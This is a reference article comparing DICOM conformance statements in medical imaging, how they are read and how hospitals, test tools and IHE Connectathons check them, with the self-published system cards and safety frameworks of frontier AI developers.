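# DICOM conformance statements as a model for self-declaration by frontier AI developers

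## What is being compared, and why?

Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM) is the international standard for storing medical images and exchanging them between machines. A hospital may buy its CT scanner from one manufacturer, its image archive from another, and its radiologists' workstations from a third. DICOM gives these systems a common file format and set of network messages. Any vendor that claims to follow the standard must supply a conformance statement, which lists the parts of DICOM that one version of its product implements and describes how it implements them. The standard includes no test of whether the statement is accurate.

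Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish their own declarations of what the models can do and what keeps them from doing harm. Much of the information in these documents comes from the companies themselves. Medical imaging has relied on untested declarations since 1993, long enough for hospitals and researchers to have found some of the problems with them. The comparison is original to this reference.

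### Why hospitals needed DICOM

Digital imaging reached hospitals in the 1970s with computed tomography (CT), and manufacturers at first stored the images in their own formats. According to the DICOM Standards Committee's *History*, in 1980 anyone other than the makers of CT and magnetic resonance scanners found it very hard to decode or even print the images. Larobina (2023) reports in *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard* that until the early 1990s radiologists generally read from printed film, while the digital original stayed on the scanner's console. Moving it usually meant carrying a tape or a magneto-optical disk to another machine, which might not be able to read it.

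According to *Reliable Images*, a case study by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), only the manufacturer's own equipment or software could open a proprietary file. Sharing images across brands was therefore difficult, expensive and unreliable. This was a nuisance for everyone, but especially for hospitals with equipment from several manufacturers, and the problem grew as hospitals built networks.

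In 1983 the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a trade association, formed a joint committee to write a common standard. The first version, ACR-NEMA 300, came out in 1985 and covered image transfer between two devices connected directly through a dedicated cable interface. Version 2.0 followed in 1988, with commands for display devices and a new scheme for identifying images, and vendors adopted it more widely. Neither version specified a file format, and a device needed an extra interface unit to use a network. The 1993 revision, which the committee renamed DICOM, moved to TCP/IP, the standard Internet protocols, and defined how to store images on disks.

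Two years later, when cardiologists joined, the joint committee became the DICOM Standards Committee, which still maintains the standard with NEMA as its secretariat. According to an undated committee brochure, its members include more than 25 manufacturers, 18 organizations of medical professionals, and 14 government agencies and trade associations. The companies that must issue conformance statements therefore help write the rules for those statements, though one of the two co-chairs represents users. The committee approves changes several times a year and marks each new edition with the year and a letter, such as 2026c. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also publishes DICOM as ISO 12052, most recently in *Health informatics* (2026).

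### Why a standard made of options needs a statement

Larobina counts roughly 80 kinds of imaging and related data that DICOM now defines. No single product needs them all. The DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM PS3.2 2026b* (2026), the part of the standard that deals with conformance, contrasts a simple film digitizer with a large storage server. The digitizer turns film into digital images and may have no use for the formats of other machines, while the server may have to accept images from many kinds of scanner. Both can follow DICOM, though they implement very different portions of it.

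DICOM divides its functions into Service-Object Pair (SOP) classes, each of which combines an operation with a kind of data. For example, storing a CT image is an SOP class with its own unique identifier. The committee changes an SOP class only in ways meant to stay compatible with older products, so vendors state their claims by SOP class and never by edition of the standard.

To claim conformance over a network, a product need only meet some general rules and support at least one SOP class, according to the DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM PS3.2 2026c* (2026). A vendor may also extend an SOP class or define a private one. A buyer therefore learns very little from the bare claim "conforms to DICOM", which could be true of a device that stores a single type of image or of an archive that handles dozens.

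This is why DICOM has conformance statements. ACR-NEMA had set only a minimum level of conformance. With DICOM, the committee specified how vendors must structure a statement of the options they have chosen, and it now supplies a template that every statement must follow. A reader who knows the standard can compare two products' statements and work out whether the products could communicate, and about what.

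The DICOM Standards Committee lists three things that the standard does not specify: which options a given type of device should have, any test of whether a product conforms to DICOM, and, most important here, procedures "to assess whether an implementation matches to its Conformance Statement." In a notice at the front of the committee's *DICOM PS3.1 2026c* (2026), the standard's introductory part, NEMA states that it has no power to police compliance and does not certify, test or inspect products for safety or health purposes.

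The DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM PS3.2 2024c* (2024) offers vendors model wording for their conformance statements. Under this wording, comparing two statements is only the first step towards knowing whether two products will work together, and the hospital, as the user, is responsible for then defining and running its own tests. Larobina criticises this arrangement, arguing that so much freedom, with no mechanism to verify compliance, led vendors to implement the standard differently and made their systems less able to work together, especially in the early years.

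### Who can do the checking

The terms for describing who vouches for what come from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfills stated requirements, and classifies it by who does the demonstrating.

When a manufacturer tests its electric kettle in its own laboratory, that is first-party assessment. When a hotel chain tests a sample before placing an order, that is second-party assessment, because the chain has an interest in the kettle as a user. When a laboratory with no tie to the manufacturer and no interest in using the kettle tests it, that is third-party assessment. If the manufacturer then formally states that the kettle meets the requirements, ISO/IEC calls the statement a declaration. The same statement from a third party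 is a certification, while one from a user has no special name.

A consultant who works on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control counts as first-party, even if they appear independent. An outside tester hired by an AI developer on the same terms would too. Regulators who enforce product laws to protect the public count as second parties because they represent users' interests.

A DICOM conformance statement is a first-party document, but it falls short of a supplier's declaration as defined in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004) because DICOM does not require test results to support it. Under the ISO/IEC standard, a declaration must be based on the results of a suitable assessment, such as testing or inspection, whoever carried it out. It must identify the product, list the requirements and any options selected, and carry the name and signature of someone responsible. The supplier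 must also have procedures for reconsidering the declaration when the design changes. ISO/IEC further recommends that different people review the results and sign the declaration, and it rejects the term "self-certification" because readers may confuse it with the work of a certification body. DICOM requires only a statement in the prescribed form, so although a careful vendor will have tested the product anyway, readers cannot assume that testing took place.

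In this report, "self-declaration" means any claim that a supplier makes about its own product, whether or not test results support it. The narrower ISO/IEC sense would exclude conformance statements by definition, and perhaps much of what AI developers publish.

### Conformance, accuracy and interoperability

People who ask whether a machine "is DICOM" may be asking about any of three things. Conformance is whether the product follows the standard. Statement accuracy is whether it does what its vendor claims in writing. Interoperability is whether it works with the particular machine it is connected to.

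The answers can differ for the same product. If a workstation handles nine SOP classes correctly but its statement lists ten, everything the workstation does follows the standard, but the statement is wrong. If a vendor admits in its statement that a scanner leaves out a data field that DICOM makes mandatory, the statement is accurate, but the scanner does not conform. A film digitizer and an archive may both conform and have accurate statements, yet be unable to exchange an image because they have no SOP class in common. Two machines from one manufacturer may implement the same misreading of the standard and still work together perfectly.

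The DICOM Standards Committee's own publications blur the distinction. In its brochure, the committee tells hospitals that they "can ensure that these tools will work together" by buying only conforming equipment, but in the standard itself it writes that DICOM "does not, by itself, guarantee interoperability." The standard's claim is more credible, and it fits what engineers found in practice. Eichelberg, Riesmeier and Jensch (2002), in *Computer supported approach for an interoperability assessment of DICOM implementations*, reported that many devices supported only some of the capabilities and options of the services they claimed, and sometimes supported even those in a non-conforming way. Non-conforming support is a failure of conformance, but the missing capabilities are harder to classify. Leaving out optional features is legitimate, and it becomes a matter of statement accuracy only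 when the vendor's statement hides the omission.

A device can also conform to DICOM without being as useful as it could be. *Ocular Imaging Challenges, Current State, and a Path to Interoperability*, a white paper on eye imaging, notes that devices sold as "DICOM-compliant" may not provide the raw data that the most valuable applications need. The US Food and Drug Administration does not require eye-imaging devices to follow DICOM before they go on the market, but since May 2022 it has let their manufacturers declare conformance as a way of meeting regulatory requirements, which gives the declaration some official weight.

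### The question for AI developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws that use the term define it by the amount of computation used in training. When developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind release such a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they applied. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the model from causing or assisting harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks across all their models. They publish some of this voluntarily and some because the law now requires it.

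For a system card, the main question is statement accuracy, or whether the model and its safeguards behave as the developer wrote. A safety framework adds a question closer to conformance, because outsiders can ask whether the developer followed its own rules. Interoperability has a looser counterpart, which is whether a model that did well in the developer's tests also behaves well in someone else's product.

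The analogy has limits. A conformance statement covers fairly narrow matters, such as whether a machine will accept a certain type of image, and the hospital that relies on it has the machine on site. Claims about a frontier model may concern whether it could help someone build a weapon, and most outsiders can reach the model only through an interface that the developer controls. ISO lists a joint working group of its conformity assessment and AI committees on assessment schemes for AI systems. For now, many customers, regulators and journalists have little beyond the developer's word, which raises the question of whether a declaration tells an outsider anything if nobody independent has tested it.

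The answer depends on distinguishing checkable claims from verified ones. A claim is checkable if its author has stated it precisely enough that someone else could find it false, using a known procedure and access they can get. A claim is verified if someone independent has tested it and found it true. This is stricter than ISO/IEC usage, which defines verification as a "confirmation of truthfulness" through objective evidence and allows the supplier to do the confirming. ISO/IEC also uses "verification" for claims about past events and results already obtained, and "validation", a confirmation of plausibility, for claims about an intended future use. Declarations about AI contain both results, such as "the model refused 98 of 100 test requests", and forecasts, such as "the model is safe to deploy".

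Suppose a vendor states that its archive accepts CT images over the network under the standard SOP class for storing them. An engineer at any hospital that owns the archive can test this by sending it a CT image, retrieving the image and comparing the two files. The claim is checkable as soon as the vendor publishes it, but it stays unverified until someone runs the test, even if it is true. If one hospital runs the test and tells nobody, the claim is verified only for that hospital. Other buyers still have only the vendor's word and the knowledge that a false claim could be caught.

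## What does a conformance statement say, and how is it read?

A conformance statement uses one row of a table to state that an archive accepts CT images. AGFA HealthCare (2025) publishes a 204-page statement for Enterprise Imaging 8.4.x, software that hospitals use to archive and view images. Its first table has more than 100 such rows, one for each kind of object the software might handle, and someone who can read one row can follow most of the document.

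### How to read one row

The row for CT images starts with the name of an SOP class, CT Image Storage, and its unique identifier, 1.2.840.10008.5.1.4.1.1.2. Vendors sometimes shorten the names, but the identifier is the same in every vendor's document.

Two columns give the product's role. A service class user (SCU) requests an operation, and a service class provider (SCP) performs it. When a CT scanner sends an image to an archive for storage, the scanner is the user and the archive is the provider. Enterprise Imaging has a "Y" in both columns because it can receive images for storage and also send them to another archive. Two products can carry out a function together only if one is a user and the other is a provider.

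Another column gives the transfer syntaxes, the ways of encoding the data as bytes. The number 258, for example, takes two bytes, 1 and 2 (1 × 256 + 2). A "Big Endian" syntax puts the 1 first and a "Little Endian" syntax puts the 2 first, so a receiver that read the bytes in the wrong order would get 513. Some syntaxes also compress the image, for instance as a JPEG. The system that opens a connection proposes one or more syntaxes for each SOP class, and the other system accepts one it supports. If they have none in common, they cannot exchange that kind of object. AGFA HealthCare lists eleven transfer syntaxes for CT images, two of them uncompressed.

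The last columns show what the product does with the images. Enterprise Imaging can display, archive and create CT images, but it does not process them to derive further information. It can create them because, according to a footnote, a user of the web viewer can reformat a scan and save the result as a new series.

Each image or message consists of attributes, which are single fields such as Patient ID, each with a numerical tag, here (0010,0020). A Type 1 attribute must have a value. A Type 2 attribute must be present but may be empty if nobody knows the value, and a Type 3 attribute is optional. In the message that an X-ray unit sends when an examination begins, the start date is Type 1, while the patient's name is Type 2 and may be empty, which is useful if an unconscious patient arrives without papers. Some attributes are mandatory only under certain conditions.

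AGFA HealthCare discloses that its archive is more lenient than the standard here. If the start date is missing, the archive by default accepts the message and fills in today's date. An X-ray unit that omits the date would therefore work with this archive but might fail with a stricter one.

Vendors may also add private attributes, for data that has no field in the standard, and private SOP classes, for whole objects that the standard does not define. The table for Enterprise Imaging includes private classes from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba. One of them, Siemens CSA Non-Image Storage, is marked "Y" for archiving and "N" for display, so the archive can store a Siemens scanner's private data and return it later but cannot display it.

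### The parts of the document

The DICOM template has eight numbered sections and five annexes. The first section, the overview, contains the tables described above, a diagram of the product's connections, and lists of the character sets and web services it supports. A table of contents comes next, followed by an introduction with the revision history, definitions and general remarks.

The implementation model, in section 4, divides the product into application entities, which are programs with their own names on the network. Enterprise Imaging has four, including one for printing and one for its web viewer, while an X-ray unit may need only one.

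Section 5 describes each service, including which fields another system can search by and how the product changes the data it receives. If an image arrives at Enterprise Imaging without a patient name, the archive inserts "Unknown^Unknown", and if the patient's sex is missing, it inserts "O", for "other". A researcher counting patients by sex would need to know that "O" can mean the sex was missing.

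Section 6 covers the settings an installer can change. Section 7 gives the sequence of messages for each task, the error codes, and how the product responds to them. Section 8 covers security measures such as encrypted connections and the removal of patients' names from images.

Annex A describes every kind of object the product creates, attribute by attribute. The other annexes cover structured reports, security details, the copying of values between objects, and the use of standard medical codes. AGFA HealthCare suggests the overview for sales staff, the services and configuration sections for the engineers who install the system, and the annexes for researchers.

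### Matching an X-ray unit with an archive

Suppose a hospital wants to connect an X-ray unit, the Philips DuraDiagnost 4.1, to Enterprise Imaging 8.4.x. Philips' *DICOM Conformance Statement DuraDiagnost 4.1*, last revised in February 2025, is 113 pages long. Assuming both vendors' statements are accurate, the hospital can make the predictions below without switching on either machine.

| Function | Identifier | X-ray unit, according to Philips | Archive, according to AGFA HealthCare | Prediction |
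|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store a digital X-ray image, ready for viewing | 1.2.840.10008.5.1.4.1.1.1.1 | User | User and provider | Works |
| Fetch the list of scheduled examinations | 1.2.840.10008.5.1.4.31 | User | Provider | Works, but some fields stay empty |
| Confirm that the archive has taken charge of an image | 1.2.840.10008.1.20.1 | User | User and provider | Should work if configured correctly |
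| Print on film | 1.2.840.10008.5.1.1.9 | User | User | Fails |

The roles for storing an image fit, so the reader next compares the transfer syntaxes. The X-ray unit proposes three uncompressed syntaxes, one Big Endian and two Little Endian. The archive accepts only the Little Endian ones, so the transfer should succeed. By default, the archive then compresses the image without loss of detail.

An installer could also go wrong with the neighbouring row. DICOM has separate SOP classes for X-ray images "for presentation", which are ready to view, and "for processing", which need further work first. The X-ray unit can send both kinds and the archive can store both, but the archive displays only images for presentation. If an installer set up the unit to send only images for processing, every transfer would succeed, but the radiologists would be unable to view the images.

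The two documents also don't cover everything the hospital needs to know. Philips explains that the older computed radiography format has some fields that the digital X-ray format lacks, and that the unit stores this information in private attributes. The archive should preserve these attributes, although it may renumber them, but the hospital would have to find out whether any of its other software can use them. The tables also don't show whether the image will look right on the radiologist's screen.

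The roles also fit for fetching the list of examinations, and the two products share a transfer syntax. The operator of the X-ray unit should therefore be able to look up a patient and see the name, date of birth and scheduled examination without typing them in.

According to Philips, the unit also requests and displays the patient's allergies and medical alerts in such a search. AGFA HealthCare lists the allergies field with the comment "Always returned empty, even if there is an allergy entered for the Patient." The medical alerts field is always empty too. The X-ray unit also requests and displays pregnancy status, but the archive's table has no row for it, so the hospital should not expect a value.

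This may be the most useful finding of the comparison, because a quick test of the connection would succeed and an operator could easily take a blank allergies field to mean that the patient has no allergies. The hospital would know from reading both documents that its staff must get this information somewhere else.

A successful transfer shows only that the archive received the image. Through a further function called storage commitment, the archive formally takes responsibility for keeping it. Until that confirmation arrives, the X-ray unit doesn't let anyone delete its copy.

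By default, the X-ray unit closes the connection after making the request, so the archive must open a new one to reply. AGFA HealthCare states that its archive first tries to reply on the original connection and opens a new one if that has closed, which should suit the unit. But the unit rejects connections from any system missing from its configuration, so the installer must add the archive to it. Philips describes replies on a new connection in the part on storage commitment, but its section on incoming connections covers only a basic connection test. Because Philips is not quite clear on this point, a careful engineer would test this function early.

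Philips discloses that if someone configures the unit to expect storage commitment from an archive that does not offer it, the unit treats the commitment as successful. An operator could then presumably delete the unit's copy of an image that no archive had committed to storing. This should not happen with Enterprise Imaging, because it declares the provider role, but a hospital with a different archive would want to know about the risk.

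Both products can send images to a printer, but neither can act as one. The X-ray unit therefore cannot print through the archive, and the hospital must connect it directly to a DICOM printer. A missing row can be just as informative. Enterprise Imaging lets other systems search for and retrieve old images, but the DuraDiagnost's table of network services has no row for searching or retrieving. An operator who wants to compare today's X-ray with last year's will need another workstation.

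A reader can even find errors without a second document. Philips states in its overview that the X-ray unit cannot add images to a CD that already has some on it, but a table fifty pages later lists this as a supported function. Philips also says in the overview that the unit stores images "only on Compact Disc", just before a table that includes DVDs. At least one statement in each pair must be wrong, and the reader would have to test the unit or call the vendor to find out which.

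### What makes the comparison possible

The comparison works because the two companies use the same identifiers. Philips abbreviates the name of the first SOP class in the table above to "Digital X-Ray Image Storage - For Pres. SOP", while AGFA HealthCare writes it out, but both give the same identifier, so they clearly mean the same class. Attributes also have shared identifiers, and allergies are (0010,2110) in both documents. If each company had instead written a paragraph about how its product "supports comprehensive patient safety information", nobody could have predicted the blank field.

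In the current template, the DICOM Standards Committee also requires vendors to mark support in tables with "Y" or "N", list only what the product supports, and leave the standard text unchanged. If a section does not apply, the vendor must keep its heading and mark it "N/A", so that every statement has the same numbering. Any extra sections go at the end. Readers can then compare the same section in two statements, and a vendor cannot quietly drop a heading that would draw attention to a missing function.

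In practice, vendors bend these rules. AGFA HealthCare adds two marks of its own, "WIP" for work in progress and "TBC" for sections it has yet to complete, including the annex on how values pass from one object to another. Its list of abbreviations defines "N/A" as either not supported or not relevant, a difference that matters to a buyer. The row for one type of breast X-ray has a "Y" under display, but according to a footnote the feature will come in a future version. Anyone who read the table without its footnotes, or fed it into a computer without them, would think the feature was already available.

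The company also includes rows for some things its product does not support, contrary to the template. But the comment on allergies is much more helpful than a missing row would have been.

Vendors must declare extensions, so buyers can see them. In the overview table, a letter code shows whether the objects a product creates follow a standard SOP class exactly, add optional attributes to it, specialize it with further requirements, or belong to a private class. Other vendors' products may be unable to interpret objects in a private class, but the buyer at least learns that the class exists.

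Each statement applies to particular versions of a product. The DICOM (2025) template includes a revision history with the date, the product version and a description of each change. The history for Enterprise Imaging shows that AGFA HealthCare removed support for Big Endian encoding from its tables with version 8.4.1, in May 2024. The DuraDiagnost can use another encoding, but a hospital with an old machine that offered only Big Endian would have had reason to check before upgrading.

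Revision histories do not always make clear what has changed. Philips issued its first statement for the DuraDiagnost 4.1 in November 2019. The second, issued more than five years later, covers the same product version but adds attributes, values and modules to the description of the images. Either the product changed without a new version number in the title, or the first statement was incomplete.

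### Why the template changed

The current template is fairly new. DICOM's Working Group 31, which deals with conformance, surveyed readers of conformance statements in May and June 2017 and received 211 responses. Schroeder, Laffin and colleagues (2022) summarized the complaints in *Revision of the DICOM Conformance Statement Template (Supplement 209)*. Statements were too technical for many of their readers, differed too much between vendors, and were often too incomplete to compare. They repeated some information and scattered related information across several sections. Many contained nothing about security, web services or whether a product could display the images it received.

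The summary does not show who responded or how many people made each complaint, so we cannot judge from it how common the faults were. But the criticism came from inside the industry. Four of the five people named on the slides worked for companies that write these documents (Siemens Healthineers, AGFA HealthCare, GE Healthcare and Philips), so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

The group responded with Supplement 209, which DICOM released at the end of 2022. The supplement introduced the long overview, which Schroeder and colleagues expected to give most readers all the key information. It also moved essential facts into tables, added the missing subjects and tightened the rules on layout. The old template had "strongly encouraged" its section numbering but not required it, because some products might need a different outline (DICOM, 2022).

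The DuraDiagnost statement still has the old layout. To find out which transfer syntaxes the X-ray unit uses, a reader must look through a separate table for each activity, such as fetching the worklist, exporting images or printing. The Enterprise Imaging statement gives the same information in its overview. AGFA HealthCare reorganized its template in the summer of 2023, while Philips kept the old arrangement in its revision of February 2025, so more than two years after the reform a hospital could still have to compare documents with different structures. Schroeder and colleagues described what they hoped the new template would achieve, but a second survey would be needed to learn whether readers now find the statements easier to use.

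A person still has to compare the statements. DICOM's web page *WG-31*, which predates the release of Supplement 209, lists an approved project for a machine-readable conformance statement and the possibility that systems might one day exchange their statements directly. Software could then do most of this comparison in seconds, provided vendors put their qualifications in the data rather than in footnotes.

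### Warnings to the buyer

Both statements include a version of the DICOM Standards Committee's model warning about interoperability, but they differ on how much testing the hospital should expect to do. Philips tells the hospital that if the documents suggest a connection should work, further tests "will be necessary" to check its function, performance, accuracy and stability. AGFA HealthCare says only that validation might be necessary "in some circumstances", but adds that users should not underestimate the work of integrating its product with others.

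Each company makes the hospital responsible for this work. AGFA HealthCare also advises the hospital to make sure that the other vendor accepts responsibility for any validation its connection requires. Here that vendor is Philips, which leaves the user to choose and run the tests. In the two documents, neither company agrees to test the connection.

The vendors also protect themselves against future changes to DICOM. Both expect the standard to evolve and tell the hospital to ensure that its other suppliers keep up. Philips reserves the right to change its products or stop delivering them as it adapts to new versions.

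AGFA HealthCare also disclaims liability for errors in the statement and for incidental or consequential damages from its use, and it may revise the text at any time without notice. A hospital that bought the archive because of an entry that turned out to be false would have to seek a remedy under its purchase contract or the general law. Hospitals that want to rely on particular entries would therefore do well to write them into the contract.

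Philips claims to have "carefully tested" its equipment to ensure that it corresponds with the statement, a claim that DICOM does not require. But the table of contents has no section for test results, so the hospital cannot see which functions the company tested, or how. AGFA HealthCare instead refers to an industry-wide testing program run by Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative to make medical systems work together, and to a separate IHE statement for its product.

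## Who checks the statements, and what have the checks found?

No organization has the job of checking conformance statements, but people and machines check parts of them in the course of other work. Two DICOM devices compare their capabilities every time they connect. Engineers run validation software, hospitals test new equipment before using it on patients, and vendors meet to test their products against one another's. Few results of these checks are published. Most of the available figures are old, and several come from press reports of conference talks.

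### Negotiation on every connection

A DICOM network connection, which the standard calls an association, begins with a negotiation. To store an image in the AGFA HealthCare archive, for example, the Philips X-ray unit would first send a numbered list of proposals, each pairing one SOP class with transfer syntaxes (encodings). The archive answers each proposal separately and returns a reason code for any it refuses. One code means that the archive does not support the "abstract syntax", a term generally equivalent to SOP class, according to AdvaPACS's *3.4 Terms and Definitions*, part of another vendor's conformance statement. Another code means that the archive supports the class but none of the proposed encodings.

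From then on, the unit may use only what the archive has accepted. If the unit had also proposed printing through the archive, the archive would have refused that proposal but could still have accepted the images.

A vendor would find it hard to hide a false claim about a whole SOP class, because the product would refuse the class the first time another machine proposed it. The hospital could then ask the vendor to explain the refusal, though a refusal does not prove that the statement is wrong, since an installer may have switched the function off.

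Negotiation reveals much less about how well a machine performs a function. *DICOM Basics using .NET and C#*, Subramanian's tutorial for programmers, traces a search. The workstation proposes the SOP class for searching and the archive accepts it. The workstation then sends its search criteria, along with empty fields for the information it wants back, and the archive returns one message for each match. The negotiation establishes that a search may take place, but not which fields the archive will fill in. The X-ray unit's request for a patient's allergies would pass the negotiation, and the field would still come back blank.

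An archive can also accept an image and then display it wrongly, which negotiation would not reveal. When a machine refuses a proposal, the only record may be a log file at one hospital, so other buyers never hear of it.

### Free validation software

In 2000 Agfa and Philips merged the programs each had been developing to test its own DICOM products. They wanted a tool that both could use in-house and that other manufacturers could have for free, because they expected equipment that had already passed the same tests to take less time to connect. The tool is now called the DICOM Validation Toolkit (DVTk) and has been open source since September 2005.

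DVTk can simulate either side of a connection. If images from a scanner never arrive in the archive, an engineer can use DVTk to simulate the scanner and send the archive a test image. If the archive accepts it, the fault probably lies with the scanner or its settings. This gives the hospital some evidence when each vendor blames the other.

DVTk checks a message in two steps. It first compares the message with a definition file of the standard's rules for that SOP class, to see whether the right attributes are present and correctly encoded. If the engineer has specified expected values, it then compares the message with those too. In one of DVTk's practice exercises, a simulated archive returns three scheduled examinations, each lacking three attributes that must have a value. DVTk reports nine errors and marks the test as failed.

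DVTk normally tests whether a product conforms to the DICOM standard, because its definition files come from the standard. But an engineer can edit a copy of a definition file so that DVTk also tests whether a claim in the vendor's conformance statement is accurate. For example, DICOM lets some machines leave the patient's name empty, but a vendor may state that its scanner always sends one. If the engineer makes the name mandatory in the edited file, DVTk will check that claim as well as the standard's rule.

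Vendors are in the best position to run such tests before they publish a statement. A practitioner's blog post, *dicom conformance statement* (2016), advises them to have the statement ready when their testing team starts work, so that the testers can check the product against it. Philips's claim of careful testing suggests that some companies do this, but outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor tested every row or only a few.

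Larobina argues that compliance-checking tools become more necessary as standards grow more complex, and that even well-meaning programmers make mistakes with a standard as intricate as DICOM. DVTk partly meets this need, but its use is voluntary.

### Acceptance tests in hospitals

The hospital has the last chance to find a fault before it affects a patient. *Interoperability Assessment for the Commissioning of Medical Imaging Acquisition Systems* (Walz-Flannigan, Weiser and colleagues, 2019), written as guidance for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), describes how to look for faults. Like the vendors, the guidance leaves the checking to the customer, and it warns that even a device that succeeds at an industry testing event may not work at a particular site.

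The hospital's physicist begins by drawing a diagram of every system that will send data to the new device or receive data from it. The team then judges the risk. If the device produces a type of image that the hospital has never handled, it could disrupt the archive for everyone, so the team first connects it to a separate test network. If the hospital knows the image type but not this software version, the team can test it on the live network with made-up patients. If the device is identical to one already in use, a single test image may be enough.

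Walz-Flannigan and colleagues recommend a "dress rehearsal" as the full test, in which the team orders an examination for a test patient, carries it out, and follows the images to every screen and archive where they should appear. They list 14 tests, including checks that the patient's details are correct, that left and right markers survive the transfer, that measurements agree between systems, and that staff can keep working when the network is down. Reading the two conformance statements alone would not reveal many of the faults these tests can find.

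The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, identified 120 serious safety events related to health information technology between January 2010 and June 2013. Walz-Flannigan and colleagues report that a significant percentage of them could be linked to problems between systems. The 120 events cover all kinds of health IT, so the figure does not show how many involved imaging or a misleading conformance statement.

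In radiotherapy, where an error in a transferred file could affect the dose, *A rapid communication from the AAPM Task Group 201* likewise tells users to test both importing and exporting DICOM data and to document any incompatibility. It mentions that some manufacturers omit scale information when exporting the computed X-ray images used to position patients. A hospital that discovers this can write a procedure to deal with it, but other hospitals may have to discover the problem for themselves.

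The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system, avoids some of this repetition by testing centrally. *Experience with DICOM for the clinical specialties in the healthcare enterprise* (Kuzmak and Dayhoff, 2003) describes how VA gave vendors outside radiology its requirements and then validated their products. VA's *VistA Imaging Approved DICOM Modality Interfaces* (2024) lists the devices that have passed its online test suite, from CT scanners to dental sensors.

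This list is among the best public evidence from the 2020s. Many entries name the software version, and if the manufacturer revises the software, the device needs validating again. Some footnotes limit the approval. For example, several Carestream X-ray systems are not approved for searching and retrieving, and the testers did not test storage commitment on one of them. Each VA hospital must also review a device's image quality before using the device on patients.

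In ISO/IEC's terms this is second-party assessment, because the VA uses the equipment. The list mainly shows which products meet the VA's own DICOM requirements. It doesn't include the number of devices that failed, so readers can't calculate a pass rate from it. The VA also warns that passing does not show how well a product will work in practice.

### The Connectathon

At a Connectathon, a testing event organized by IHE, a vendor can test its product against those of many competitors within a week, whereas a hospital can test a new device only against the systems it owns.

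IHE writes profiles, which are detailed instructions for using DICOM and other standards to carry out a common task, such as scheduling an examination and storing its images. Each profile divides the task among roles called actors. IHE's *Connectathon Results* explains that a vendor chooses its profiles and actors, and IHE assigns tests for each combination. The product must complete them with a required number of partners. Neutral monitors watch the tests and inspect the evidence. If a test fails, the engineers may fix the software on the spot and try again. After the Connectathon, its managers spend several days reviewing the results before publishing them.

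The tests have to cover more than whether a message arrives. *IHE cross-enterprise document sharing for imaging*, an article on testing software, distinguishes between exchanging data, extracting information from it, and acting on that information correctly. For instance, an archive might receive a corrected patient name and read it properly but fail to update the patient's older images.

IHE publishes only completed tests, so a vendor whose product is missing from the results for a profile may have failed the tests or never attempted them. IHE also tells vendors not to advertise their results as "certification" or "validation", because it does not regard the Connectathon as a certification event.

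One event report does include tests that did not pass in its total. *Tenth IHE Europe Connectathon a Success* (2012), a short news item about the April 2010 event in Bordeaux, reports that 66 companies brought 94 systems and more than 250 engineers. They ran 2,250 interoperability tests, of which 1,950 (87%) passed.

This is a respectable rate, but it probably overstates how well the products worked when they arrived in Bordeaux, since engineers could repair faults during the week. The news item does not explain what happened in the other 300 tests. Radiology was only one of five fields, so many of the tests may not have involved DICOM. The figure measures interoperability under favourable conditions, with the engineers who wrote the software in the room. A hospital that installs the same products later will have different settings and perhaps different versions.

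The testing has since grown. IHE's public database, which anyone can search by company, now covers 899 companies, 89 events and 207 profiles. It is a useful supplement to the conformance statement for buyers, because each entry records that a company's product worked with other vendors' products at least once.

Pathologists and their suppliers have held similar DICOM Connectathons since 2017. *Interoperable slide microscopy viewer and annotation tool for imaging data science* reports results for Slim, a program for viewing microscope slides, from the Connectathons before two conferences in 2020 and 2022. Slim worked with archives from five companies and cloud services from Google and Microsoft, and it displayed images from four manufacturers' slide scanners. These interoperability results are recent and specific, but Slim's developers chose what to report, and they describe only successes.

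Third parties also test some functions. *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* describes a validation program for sharing medical images, begun in 2016 with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Products that pass its tests receive a seal that vendors can show customers. The program later contributed its tests to an international scheme run by IHE. Such schemes check products against selected profiles, so a seal covers only a small part of the claims in a 200-page conformance statement.

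### What one reader learned from 39 statements

The earliest study is David Clunie's *Survey of DICOM Conformance Statements*, from 1996. Clunie, who later helped write the AAPM guidance, spent six months asking vendors for their statements by telephone, letter, email and an online discussion forum. He obtained 39 statements from 23 organizations, including three academic institutions. The statements covered 13 devices that produce images, such as scanners, as well as 11 workstations, 4 archives and a few other kinds of product.

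All 39 statements that Clunie obtained followed the prescribed layout and contained the information he was looking for. They were hard to get, though. Several major vendors ignored repeated requests, and no Japanese vendor supplied a statement. Clunie got some of the documents from vendors' competitors or from customers in other countries. Seventeen of the 39 existed only on paper.

During Clunie's survey, a buyer invited bids for an imaging device and required each bidder to enclose a conformance statement. None of the five bidders did, although four were known to meet the technical requirements, so in this case the lack of a statement was poor evidence that a bidder fell short of them. Clunie blamed a lack of awareness among the buyers and the sales staff. Electronic copies became easier to find towards the end of his survey, and many can now be downloaded quickly. For example, the American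 Academy of Ophthalmology posts a list of statements for eye-imaging devices, according to *Ocular Imaging Challenges, Current State, and a Path to Interoperability*.

Clunie found several likely problems by reading the statements, without testing any equipment. One archive supported only C-GET for retrieving images, a method that returns them over the same connection that carried the request. Only one workstation in the survey could use it. Most products relied on C-MOVE, in which the archive sends the images over a separate connection, as NEMA's *DICOM PS3.4 2026c* (2026) still specifies. A hospital that bought this archive would have had trouble getting its images out, even if everything in the vendor's statement was true.

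Another vendor claimed that its image server supported every form of JPEG compression that DICOM defined. Clunie suspected that the statement's author did not realize what this entailed. A server that accepts a compressed image must be able to decompress it for any recipient that cannot read the compressed form. An experienced reader could tell the claim was doubtful because it was so broad.

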